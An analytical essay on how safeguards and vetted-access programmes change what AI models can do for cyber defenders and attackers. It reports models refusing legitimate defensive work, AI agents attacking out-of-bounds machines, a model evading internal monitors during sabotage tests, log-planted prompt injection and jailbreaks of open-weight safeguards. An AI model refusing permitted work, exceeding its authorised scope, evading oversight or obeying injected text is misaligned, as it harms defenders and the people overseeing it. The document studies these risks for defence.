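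For some work, therefore, an open-weight model is better than a refusal but still of little use. If GLM-5.2 is about as good as Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, a penetration tester who switched to it from a blocked GPT-5.5 would go from zero exploits to about 15. Without its filter, GPT-5.5 built 120. Hosted models have also improved since July. Unless open-weight models keep pace, L / H will fall, and switching will be worthwhile only where filters block a larger share of the work.

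### What has to be ready before an incident

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also recommends planning for refusals when choosing investigation tools.

The hardware is a serious obstacle for small organisations. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). CAISI ran a version that stores each parameter in eight bits, using rented cloud servers with high-end Nvidia chips. The parameters alone need about 753 gigabytes of memory in that version, far more than one graphics processor can hold. A defender could also rent servers and avoid a model provider's filter, but the logs would then be on someone else's machines. Downloading the model over a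 one-gigabit connection would take at least an hour and 40 minutes, if the connection still worked during the attack.

A reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure wrote that four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop computers, are enough to run GLM-5.2 for this kind of investigation. Four of them have 512 gigabytes of memory in total, so the model would have to be compressed further than the eight-bit version, which CAISI checked performs about as well as the original. A team using a smaller version would need to test its performance itself.

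Staff may be harder to find than hardware. Someone has to keep the model running, connect it to the logs and recognise when its conclusions are wrong. Hugging Face employs many people who can do this, but a hospital with two IT staff probably employs none. Perrigo reports that dozens of companies, led by Nvidia, have formed an alliance to develop open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Ready-made tools could reduce the setup work, but someone would still have to check the results.

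An intruder may leave text in the logs that instructs the AI agent reading them to ignore evidence or send data elsewhere. In CAISI's tests, publicly known attacks of this kind never took control of GLM-5.2, but an automated search for new attacks succeeded against it sooner than against the American hosted models. A careful team would run the model without internet access or permission to change anything.

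Schmalbach recommends rehearsing the full process on realistic malicious files to see whether the hosted service accepts them and whether the local model can handle their length. A rehearsal could also show whether a much smaller model would be enough. Another commenter on Hugging Face's post asked whether Qwen 3.6 27B, which has about one twenty-eighth as many parameters as GLM-5.2, would be "enough" for a company without a large server. The replies did not settle the question, but a team could find out by giving the small model logs from an old break-in and comparing its answers with what the team already knows happened.

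## What trusted access gives defenders, and to whom

Security staff who don't want to run a model themselves can ask a developer to relax the safeguards on a hosted one. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this to people they have vetted. Approved users may get fewer blocks on a model that anyone can buy, access to a stronger model that the public can't use or can use only behind a strict filter, or both. In the earlier notation, fewer blocks change g and a stronger model changes m. The defender still has to supply the scaffold and the budget.

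### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. The wording of a request often doesn't show whether a defender or an attacker sent it, so OpenAI proposed in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) to check the person as well as the request. Teams that needed even more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group.

GPT-5.4-Cyber followed in April. Riley (2026) counts it as the first of four models OpenAI has released specifically for security work this year (*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up to the programme. Seven were banks, and most of the others were large technology or security companies. The US and British government testers also received the model.

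In May, OpenAI set three levels of access for GPT-5.5. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a user who wanted to check a repair by using an exploit for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. On a default account, either the filter flagged the request or GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to practise on, but would not run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the third level, prepared the live attack and broke into a test service.

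The middle level was therefore enough for checking a patch, but penetration testing required the top level. OpenAI said it would still block vetted users from stealing credentials, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems.

OpenAI reorganised access in August under Daybreak, its wider cyber-defence scheme. Daybreak Blue removes the deployment filter from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds the models OpenAI trained for security work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the models on a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or bypassing a login, by counting how many each model completed.

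| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Default | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filter added only half a percentage point, because GPT-5.6 Sol's trained refusals stopped nearly everything else. In ExploitGym, the filter did almost all the blocking. Differences in the requests may partly explain this. ExploitGym gives the model a contained exercise, while one of OpenAI's examples is an explicit request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Few defenders need such a tool, so the 2.0% is a poor guide to how well Daybreak Blue works for malware analysis or patch checking.

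Only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied the cookie tool. Either a tester on a company laptop or a thief on a stolen one could use the same code, so at this level OpenAI relies heavily on having approved the right people.

The newest model in Daybreak Red is GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, it finds and validates exploitable flaws within limits that the researcher sets. Riley reports that a select group of approved customers got it first, in November, and that the rest of Daybreak Red would get it within weeks. The public can use Astra, but *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not made all of Astra's cyber abilities equally accessible.

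OpenAI verifies members' identities, monitors their use and, since September, requires individual members to have hardware security keys. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved networks. OpenAI's June terms limited Trusted Access to a customer's own staff and to systems they own or have permission to test. A larger contract does not guarantee access to a cyber model.

### Anthropic's programmes

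Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a very strong model, to a small group. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the arrangement announced in April gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

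The Cyber Verification Program offered the other benefit, fewer blocks on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, which anyone could already buy. The program was free to join, but members did not get Mythos. In August, Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* to give them "Mythos-class access" later.

On October 6, Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers. All three now include Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier. Glasswing members move to the highest tier without a new review of their access to current models.

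| Level | Who can apply | Main work unlocked | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | The model still refuses many attack requests |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Penetration testing, exploit validation, advanced flaw research | Authorised systems only, newest model released in stages |
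| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | No penetration testing or exploit development |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | No attacks on critical infrastructure or research into the most severe techniques |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Review with the US government |

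Anthropic bans some activities at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and mass destruction of data. Members normally have to let the company retain their data so it can look for misuse, and the programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work.

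That requirement matters to a company investigating a break-in. With an approved account, Hugging Face might have been able to use Claude to read its logs without being blocked, but Anthropic would usually have kept a copy, including any passwords the logs contained. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the retained data in cloud systems they control.

Riley reports that Google similarly offered Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first when it launched the model in September.

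Public enrolment figures are incomplete. Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) reports that Glasswing grew from about 50 participants to roughly 200 in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those with access. OpenAI's target was thousands of verified individuals, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*. But only about 30 partners could use the strongest model, an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, in June, according to CyberMaterial.

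These figures can't simply be added together, because some count people and others count organisations, and five of Glasswing's launch partners are also among the 17 names that OpenAI published in April. They also predate Daybreak's two tiers and Anthropic's October expansion, both of which probably raised the numbers.

### Fewer blocks or a stronger model

Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Mythos 5 with safeguards off. The results show that a stronger model can make a large difference or almost none. The open-source programs in the tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that automatically tests such software for flaws.

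| Test and result counted | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz targets: at least a crash | 79.4% | 80% | 0.6 points |
| Firefox: working exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% | 36 points |

On the Firefox test, a penetration tester with default access probably scores at or near zero, as Opus 4.8 did with its safeguards on. Lifting the filter on Opus 5 could raise the tester's score to about 52%, and moving to Mythos 5 could add another 36 points. If the tester moved to the stronger model first, it would add almost nothing until Anthropic lifted the filter. This was the position of Fable 5's customers, who had bought the public counterpart of Mythos 5 but could not build exploits with it.

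Over the summer, members of the Cyber Verification Program would have been 36 points short of the Mythos 5 score even if Anthropic had removed every block on Opus 5. An approved red team (staff who attack their own organisation to test it) can now use Mythos 5.1, which built a working exploit in 98.0% of its attempts. The remaining gap between that score and what the team can do should come mainly from its tools, its budget and any blocks that still apply at its access tier.

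A team that only looks for flaws in its own source code may need neither benefit, because the two models perform almost equally on that work and Opus 5's default filter allows it.

OpenAI's cyber models offer both benefits. The company said in May that the first GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and would not beat it on every test. The June update was also more capable. TestingCatalog reports that it scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5, or about 50% more successes. OpenAI's setup must have differed from that of Wang and colleagues, who measured 13.4% for GPT-5.5.

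More permissive models do not always perform better. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym but did worse on a test of finding flaws and writing reports about them. OpenAI attributes the weaker result to GPT-5.6-Cyber's sometimes shorter, less detailed reports. Sol with Daybreak Blue did best on ExploitBench with the standard 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. A security team might sensibly start with Sol and use GPT-5.6-Cyber for requests that Sol refuses.

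GPT-6 Cyber and Astra, the newest pair, are also close in capability. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, but Riley notes that Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. For a Daybreak Red customer, most of the benefit over Astra may therefore come from fewer refusals.

Under these programmes, how much of a tested score a defender can use depends on their level of access. An approved defender with unfiltered GPT-5.5, Codex and about $35 per task would have had much the same conditions as Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym tests, so 13.4% was a reasonable estimate of the usable score on those tasks. For a default customer, the estimate was zero. The middle level of Trusted Access probably fell somewhere in between, because in May OpenAI had loosened the filter for those users but not removed it.

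### The average across defenders

Defenders' average success rate can be low even when those with top-tier access score high. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of defenders have default access and succeed at a task 2% of the time, 18% have middle-tier access and succeed 30% of the time, and 2% have top-tier access and match the tested score of 60%. The average success rate across all defenders would be about 8%.

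| Access | Share of defenders | Success rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 80% | 2% | 1.6 points |
| Middle tier | 18% | 30% | 5.4 points |
| Top tier | 2% | 60% | 1.2 points |
| All defenders | 100% | | 8.2% |

If q is the share of defenders in each tier and s is their success rate, the average is

q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + q₃s₃ = 0.80 × 2% + 0.18 × 30% + 0.02 × 60% = 8.2%.

A new model that raised the top tier from 60% to 90% would add 30 points to the published score but only 0.6 points to the average. Moving one defender in ten from default access to the middle tier would add 2.8 points to the average, and a better filter that raised default users' success rate from 2% to 10% would add 6.4. Developers who want to help the most defenders therefore have good reason to reduce false alarms in the default filter as well as work on new cyber models.

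Counting every defender equally may understate the value of the top tier, because a browser maker protects far more people than a small company's IT department does. Suppose top-tier defenders protect 40% of the world's machines, middle-tier defenders another 40% and default users the remaining 20%. The average weighted by machines would be 0.4 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.2 × 2%, or 36.4%. Anthropic's choice of first partners makes more sense on this measure, since Apple, Google and Microsoft write software that nearly everyone uses.

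Those machines become safer only after someone fixes the flaws and the owners install the fixes. Anthropic counted more than 129,000 flaws found through Glasswing between April and July, 33,000 of them high-risk, according to the Korean news report *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026). ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* reports that Anthropic has identified disclosure, verification and patching as the bottleneck. A high success rate at finding flaws may therefore overstate the protection that the top tier provides to everyone else.

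### Delay and exclusion

Approval can take longer than an attack. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but it warns that high demand is slowing the Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Users who reach Mythos through another company's cloud wait about five more business days after approval. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a company that applied only after discovering a similar attack could easily get access after most of it was over.

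Anthropic reduces the delay by giving applicants for a higher tier any lower tier they qualify for while they wait. That would help an incident responder, who needs only Defense Access, more than a penetration tester. Preparation also matters after approval. A team in Anthropic's developer console can have up to 75 users on Red Team Access, including every administrator. If it exceeds that limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it removes the excess users. A company that hurriedly added staff during a break-in could lock out the people already working on it.

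A longer delay came from the staged release of stronger models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Glasswing partners in April but did not open Mythos-class models to the wider verification programme until October. In June, it said it did not yet have safeguards strong and precise enough for general release. That is a good reason not to sell an unrestricted model to everyone, but a weaker reason to make vetted penetration testers wait. The company could already check who they were, although reviewing thousands of applicants takes staff and time.

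Small organisations have trouble meeting some of the conditions. An individual can join Defense Access with identity documents and a paid plan, but a freelance penetration tester can't get Red Team Access. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Every Red Team applicant must also attest to background checks and control over staff devices. These checks probably keep out some criminals, but probably also some honest testers who can't provide the paperwork.

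Approval doesn't remove the budget problem either. When Mythos 5.1 joined the programme, subscribers to Anthropic's Pro plan could use it only by buying extra credits. Subscribers to the more expensive Max plan could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined. An approved freelancer could therefore have access to the same model as a bank but run it for far fewer hours.

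Access depends on an applicant's country as well as its size. Anthropic considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model to other uses or that a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations whose customers are mainly military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies. The US government takes part in the review for the highest tier, which may make foreign infrastructure operators reluctant to apply even if they qualify. ERP Today reports that Glasswing's June expansion reached more than 15 countries, but Anthropic did not name them. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible in the US and abroad.

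The companies have responded to exclusion mainly by offering money, staff and finished services. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. Anthropic (2026) has started a programme that sends engineers to critical infrastructure operators, and it offers free security scans to open-source projects.

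Small organisations can also hire a firm that already has access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes partners such as IBM, Accenture and NCC Group using Daybreak models on their customers' systems. Customers receive the findings or repairs, but not access to the model. Anthropic permits similar services after a separate review, but does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model directly.

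Working through a partner may suit a hospital with two IT staff better than having its own account. The partner supplies the tools and checks the results, so the hospital benefits from the partner's usable score without running the model itself. But the benefit lasts only as long as the engagement, and the hospital has to find a partner with time to help. A subsidy that paid for both access and repairs would help such a hospital more than one that paid only for access.

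### Refusals and misuse after approval

Approved users still encounter refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Security researchers complained to OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was supposed to be its most permissive model, persistently refused requests. Anthropic warns that its models may refuse, and its filters may block, work that an approved user's tier allows.

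In response, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. It completed 95.0% of OpenAI's own set of requests, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. The difference is larger for jobs that require several requests. If a job needed five such requests and refusals were independent, GPT-5.5-Cyber would complete all five about 6% of the time and GPT-5.6-Cyber about 77%. The success rate on real jobs would be lower, because a completed request doesn't always produce working code.

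Blocks can also have an administrative cause. At many companies, Anthropic's approval has no effect until an administrator assigns it to the right role or workspace. A tester who forgets this may blame the filter for a refusal that their own company could fix. For other unexpected blocks, OpenAI asks users to send its support staff the exact message and a description of the task. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises that a given request will always go through, so a rehearsal on realistic files is worthwhile even for approved teams.

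Looser safeguards also create a risk that an approved user will misuse the model or that an attacker will take over the user's account. OpenAI states on its application form that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Identity checks can deter a criminal who wants to stay anonymous, but they do little to stop a dishonest employee at an approved firm. The companies therefore also monitor use and can withdraw access. Anthropic limits login keys to reduce the risk from stolen accounts. Until December 15, a key for Defense Access can last no more than seven days, and after that date the tier will not accept such keys.

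Monitoring also has weaknesses, so it can't fully replace vetting or limits on what the model can reach. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when outside customers use Astra, the company monitors all the model's tool use for misaligned behaviour. It also reports that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI saw this mostly in tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so the result doesn't show that Astra would do the same for an ordinary customer.

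An honest tester can also cause harm if the model attacks the wrong machine, as OpenAI's own models did at Hugging Face. OpenAI tested for this by surrounding an assigned target with other services made easy to break into. Riley reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something out of bounds in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's observed rate fell to zero.

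The tempting targets make this a harsh test, so the rates may not apply to ordinary work. OpenAI still advises members to run security tasks in isolated environments, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet. A researcher building an exploit against a private copy of a program can easily do this, but a penetration tester hired to test a client's live systems cannot fully do so and has to rely more on the model staying within its instructions.

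## Comparing attackers and defenders on equal terms

A model's tested score can be far above what most defenders get from it, but this doesn't necessarily give attackers an advantage, because they need access to the model too. A thief with an ordinary GPT-5.5 account faces the same filter as a bank with one.

Let T be the tested score, D the defender's usable score and A the attacker's, all on the same tasks. The test overstates what the defender can do by T − D and what the attacker can do by T − A. The difference between those two amounts is

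(T − D) − (T − A) = A − D.

Because the tested score cancels out, a large gap between T and D doesn't show that the attacker is ahead, though it is bad for the defender.

### Four combinations of access

The table applies this to GPT-5.5's ExploitGym scores with its filter off and on. "Unrestricted" means the user has the tested model without the filter. Attackers and defenders both have the testers' scaffold and budget.

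| | Defender has default access | Defender has unrestricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker has default access | Attacker 0%, defender 0%. The tested score overstates both. | Attacker 0%, defender 13.4%. The tested score fits the defender and overstates the attacker. |
| Attacker has unrestricted access | Attacker 13.4%, defender 0%. The tested score fits the attacker and overstates the defender. | Attacker 13.4%, defender 13.4%. The tested score fits both. |

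The defender is at a disadvantage only when the attacker has unrestricted access and the defender does not. With a closed model, that usually means the attacker has bypassed the safeguards, stolen the weights or misused an approved account. Trusted access programmes aim to give only defenders unrestricted access.

Open-weight models complicate the table because anyone who can run one has unrestricted access to a somewhat weaker model. An attacker with such a model, or a defender who has it ready, can reach its score, L, no matter how strict OpenAI's filter is.

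### The argument that safeguards favour attackers

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) of Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, argues that refusals now hurt defenders more than attackers. The penalty is the time analysts lose when a model refuses legitimate work. Attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse, he argues, but most defenders can't, because they depend on a few cloud providers and lack the computing power and staff to run a strong model themselves. He thinks the penalty was justified when closed models were far ahead, but says open-weight models have since closed most of the gap. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, describes a similar "structural imbalance", though it adds that developers can't take users' claims of authorisation at face value.

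There is strong evidence that attackers can find permissive models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a September test in which Scale AI gave six models 1,849 single-message misuse prompts written by people. The prompts covered eight kinds of attack capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts, or about 814. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts.

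These figures measure willingness more than skill, because the judge assessed what an answer contained, not whether any code worked. They also don't show that the best two models can tell attackers from defenders, because a model that refused every request would score 0%. Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and they word requests on the same topic in four ways to check whether a model's caution rises with the risk, but the 44% and 16% figures cover only the misuse prompts.

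Other tests have also found that open-weight safeguards are weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Its successor, GLM-5.3, has more safeguards, but in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but their result is consistent with the other tests.

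The claim that most defenders can't make the same choice is weaker. Anyone, including a hospital, can download GLM-5.3, and a defender doesn't need to own the servers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an exploit-building experiment at the research group Epoch AI that used GLM-5.3 through paid outside providers, none of which blocked the work. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai presented the model's launch partly as a way to get advanced defensive tools to open-source developers and smaller security teams. Bianco himself advises teams to keep a fallback model or choose one that won't refuse, which assumes that at least some of them can.

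Defenders can also seek vetted access to models. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a technology firm's blog post, describes the same imbalance as Bianco but recommends that defenders apply to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes. The imbalance therefore mainly affects defenders who have neither approval nor a tested substitute when an attack begins. That could still be most defenders, since Hugging Face itself started with models that blocked its work. No survey has counted them, but if teams recorded how often their models refuse, as Bianco suggests, each could at least see how much refusals affect its own work.

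Attackers and governments could both make defenders' position worse. WWT reports that some attackers now put content in malware to trigger refusals in the models that analyse it. A filter that rarely interrupts routine malware analysis might therefore often interrupt analysis of malware from a careful attacker. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a US ban on Chinese models would have kept Hugging Face from using its substitute, GLM-5.2. Such a ban would do little to stop an attacker abroad from using the same model.

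### Whether open-weight models are nearly as able

In July, British and American government testers compared closed models with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 built no complete exploits for ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models built an average of 20. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

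GLM-5.3, released in August, narrowed the gap. Fasano and colleagues found that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete exploits on its own. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) gives its CyberGym score as 84.5%, compared with the 78.8% Anthropic reported for Opus 4.8 with safeguards off. Longer attacks remained harder. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but still behind the leading closed ones.

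Epoch AI combines results from several tests into a single cyber index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on that index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarised the finding in *The Epoch Brief* in October, so the comparison is with closed models from about the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

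A November test by the evaluation company Vals AI suggests a smaller gap. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026), a report from Kyrgyzstan, describes a DeepSeek model as only slightly behind OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model at hacking networks. On a Vals AI leaderboard, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 73.69% at $0.11 per test, and Daybreak Blue scores 72.98% at $3.97. But the models ranked 10th to 26th are within about four points of one another, so the leaderboard may not separate strong models well.

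Model prices matter if "equal terms" includes equal spending. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. The extra runs would help an attacker only if DeepSeek had some chance of success, and it did worse on the same network than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older.

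"Nearly as able" is therefore a fair description of open-weight models' skill at finding flaws, but less so of their skill at building complete exploits or carrying out long attacks. Bianco's argument requires only that they offer more than a filtered closed model gives a defender, and such a model gives almost no help with building exploits.

### What blocking the strongest models still achieves

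Attackers with open-weight models still lack the blocked models' extra capabilities. On ExploitBench in July, a perfect filter would have kept attackers from using a model that built about 20 complete exploits and left them with an open-weight model that built none.

In reply to the case against restrictions, Fasano and colleagues point out that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to vetted partners, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. The R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* expresses doubt that slowing public access would stop attackers, but still treats who gets the technology first as the important question.

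Defenders' head start lasted only about four months, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April to Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3's weights in August. Fasano and colleagues write that comparable models "have now arrived". Filters that block Mythos Preview's level of ability therefore no longer deny attackers much, and only the filters on stronger models, such as Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, still do. Z.ai gave defenders a much shorter lead with GLM-5.3. Axios reports that the company planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments.

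Lambert, an AI researcher, disputes how much the delay was worth. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had come out with open weights in April. He expected existing kinds of incidents to become more frequent, but no new kind of disaster. His main evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stood by the claim but wrote that he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

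A quiet September is evidence against the view that permissive models immediately give attackers a decisive lead, so Lambert's evidence weakens both Bianco's case and Anthropic's. It doesn't show that an open release in April would have been harmless, because by September the vetted partners had been finding flaws for five months.

The value of a head start also depends on how fast fixes reach users. In Ament and colleagues' experiment, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six Firefox releases in a row. Defenders' early access can therefore help attackers if it produces fixes that are public for days before they ship. Ament and colleagues recommend shipping fixes faster and keeping them private until release, which a software maker can do regardless of which AI model it uses.

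### What different attackers can obtain

An amateur with an ordinary account is likely to have worse tools and less money than testers, and so performs at or below the default score. A tested score greatly overstates the threat from an amateur.

A criminal group can run an open-weight model privately, so L is a better estimate of its score. Ament and colleagues tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. Attacking each Firefox release cost them about $1,000, but they spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preparation and early trials. They spent about as much on Chrome and failed. Later attacks would be cheap for a group that could afford the preparation, but a lone hacker might never complete it.

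Exploit-building may also be the wrong skill to measure for criminals. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that privately run agents could help it with many tasks at once. If so, a model with a modest exploit score could still be very useful to a gang that relies mostly on stolen passwords. Attack scores can therefore be a poor measure of a model's usefulness to attackers, for the same reason as with log analysts.

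State-backed groups have more options, including trying to steal weights or building their own models. Oathout and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's commercial coding tool against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Open-weight models were available at the time, so attackers don't always choose the most permissive model. An insider at a vetted company could come closest to the tested score, at least until the developer noticed.

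A defender should therefore compare its own score with those of the attackers it expects. A small hospital will probably face criminals with open-weight models. A weapons manufacturer has to assume that some attackers come close to the tested score.

### Source code and lawful access

Defenders can sometimes do better than the test score because they have information the model lacked in the test. A company's own penetration testers may have network diagrams, test accounts and a copy of the system they can safely break and restore. An analyst who sees a strange login can call the employee. On simulated networks such as The Last Ones, the model has to discover much of this information for itself.

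Access to source code gives defenders a similar advantage. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* reports that one of the company's tools found previously unknown flaws by reasoning over entire codebases. The owner of a private program can use such a tool on the original code, while an attacker may have only the compiled version. Opus 5's default rules should allow the owner's search and block the attacker's. The advantage is smaller for open-source software, which both sides can read, and it will shrink as models get better at reconstructing code from compiled programs. It also can't raise a defender's results above an ExploitGym score, because the model already has the source code in that test.

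An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a program has ten flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a and the defender with probability d, independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it. The chance that the attacker has at least one flaw the defender missed is

1 − [1 − a(1 − d)]¹⁰.

| Attacker's access | Defender's access | a | d | Chance of at least one missed flaw |
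|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| Default | Default | 10% | 10% | 61% |
| Open-weight | Default | 40% | 10% | 99% |
| Open-weight | Open-weight | 40% | 40% | 94% |
| Open-weight | Unrestricted, with private source code | 40% | 80% | 57% |

Equal scores favour the attacker here because the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. Restricting both sides equally lowers the danger from 94% to 61%, even though each loses four-fifths of its ability. In the situation Bianco describes, the attacker switches to an open-weight model and the defender doesn't, which raises the danger to 99%.

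Real defenders rarely fix everything in time, so an attacker's true chances could be higher. But two people using the same model tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. So even a team with a stronger closed model might want to run GLM-5.3 on its own code, to see what an attacker using it would find.

### The proposal to report results before and after safeguards

A and D are hard to estimate because developers often publish only T. In 2025, Bowen and colleagues proposed that companies report three kinds of result: what a model can do without safeguards, how often it refuses dangerous requests with safeguards in place, and how well the safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the proposal, found that most companies reported either the first or the second. OpenAI's report on its o1 model was the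 main exception.

They used a chemistry test to show why both matter. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70% to 75% of multiple-choice questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote some of the questions as 39 openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half and o1 with less than 15%. The multiple-choice scores alone would have made the two models look about equally risky to release to the public.

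Some companies may not want to publish details that could help attackers. Bowen and colleagues would let these companies publish only whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and give the full results to government institutes, which would publish summaries. The second draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers also called for comparisons of risk with and without safeguards.

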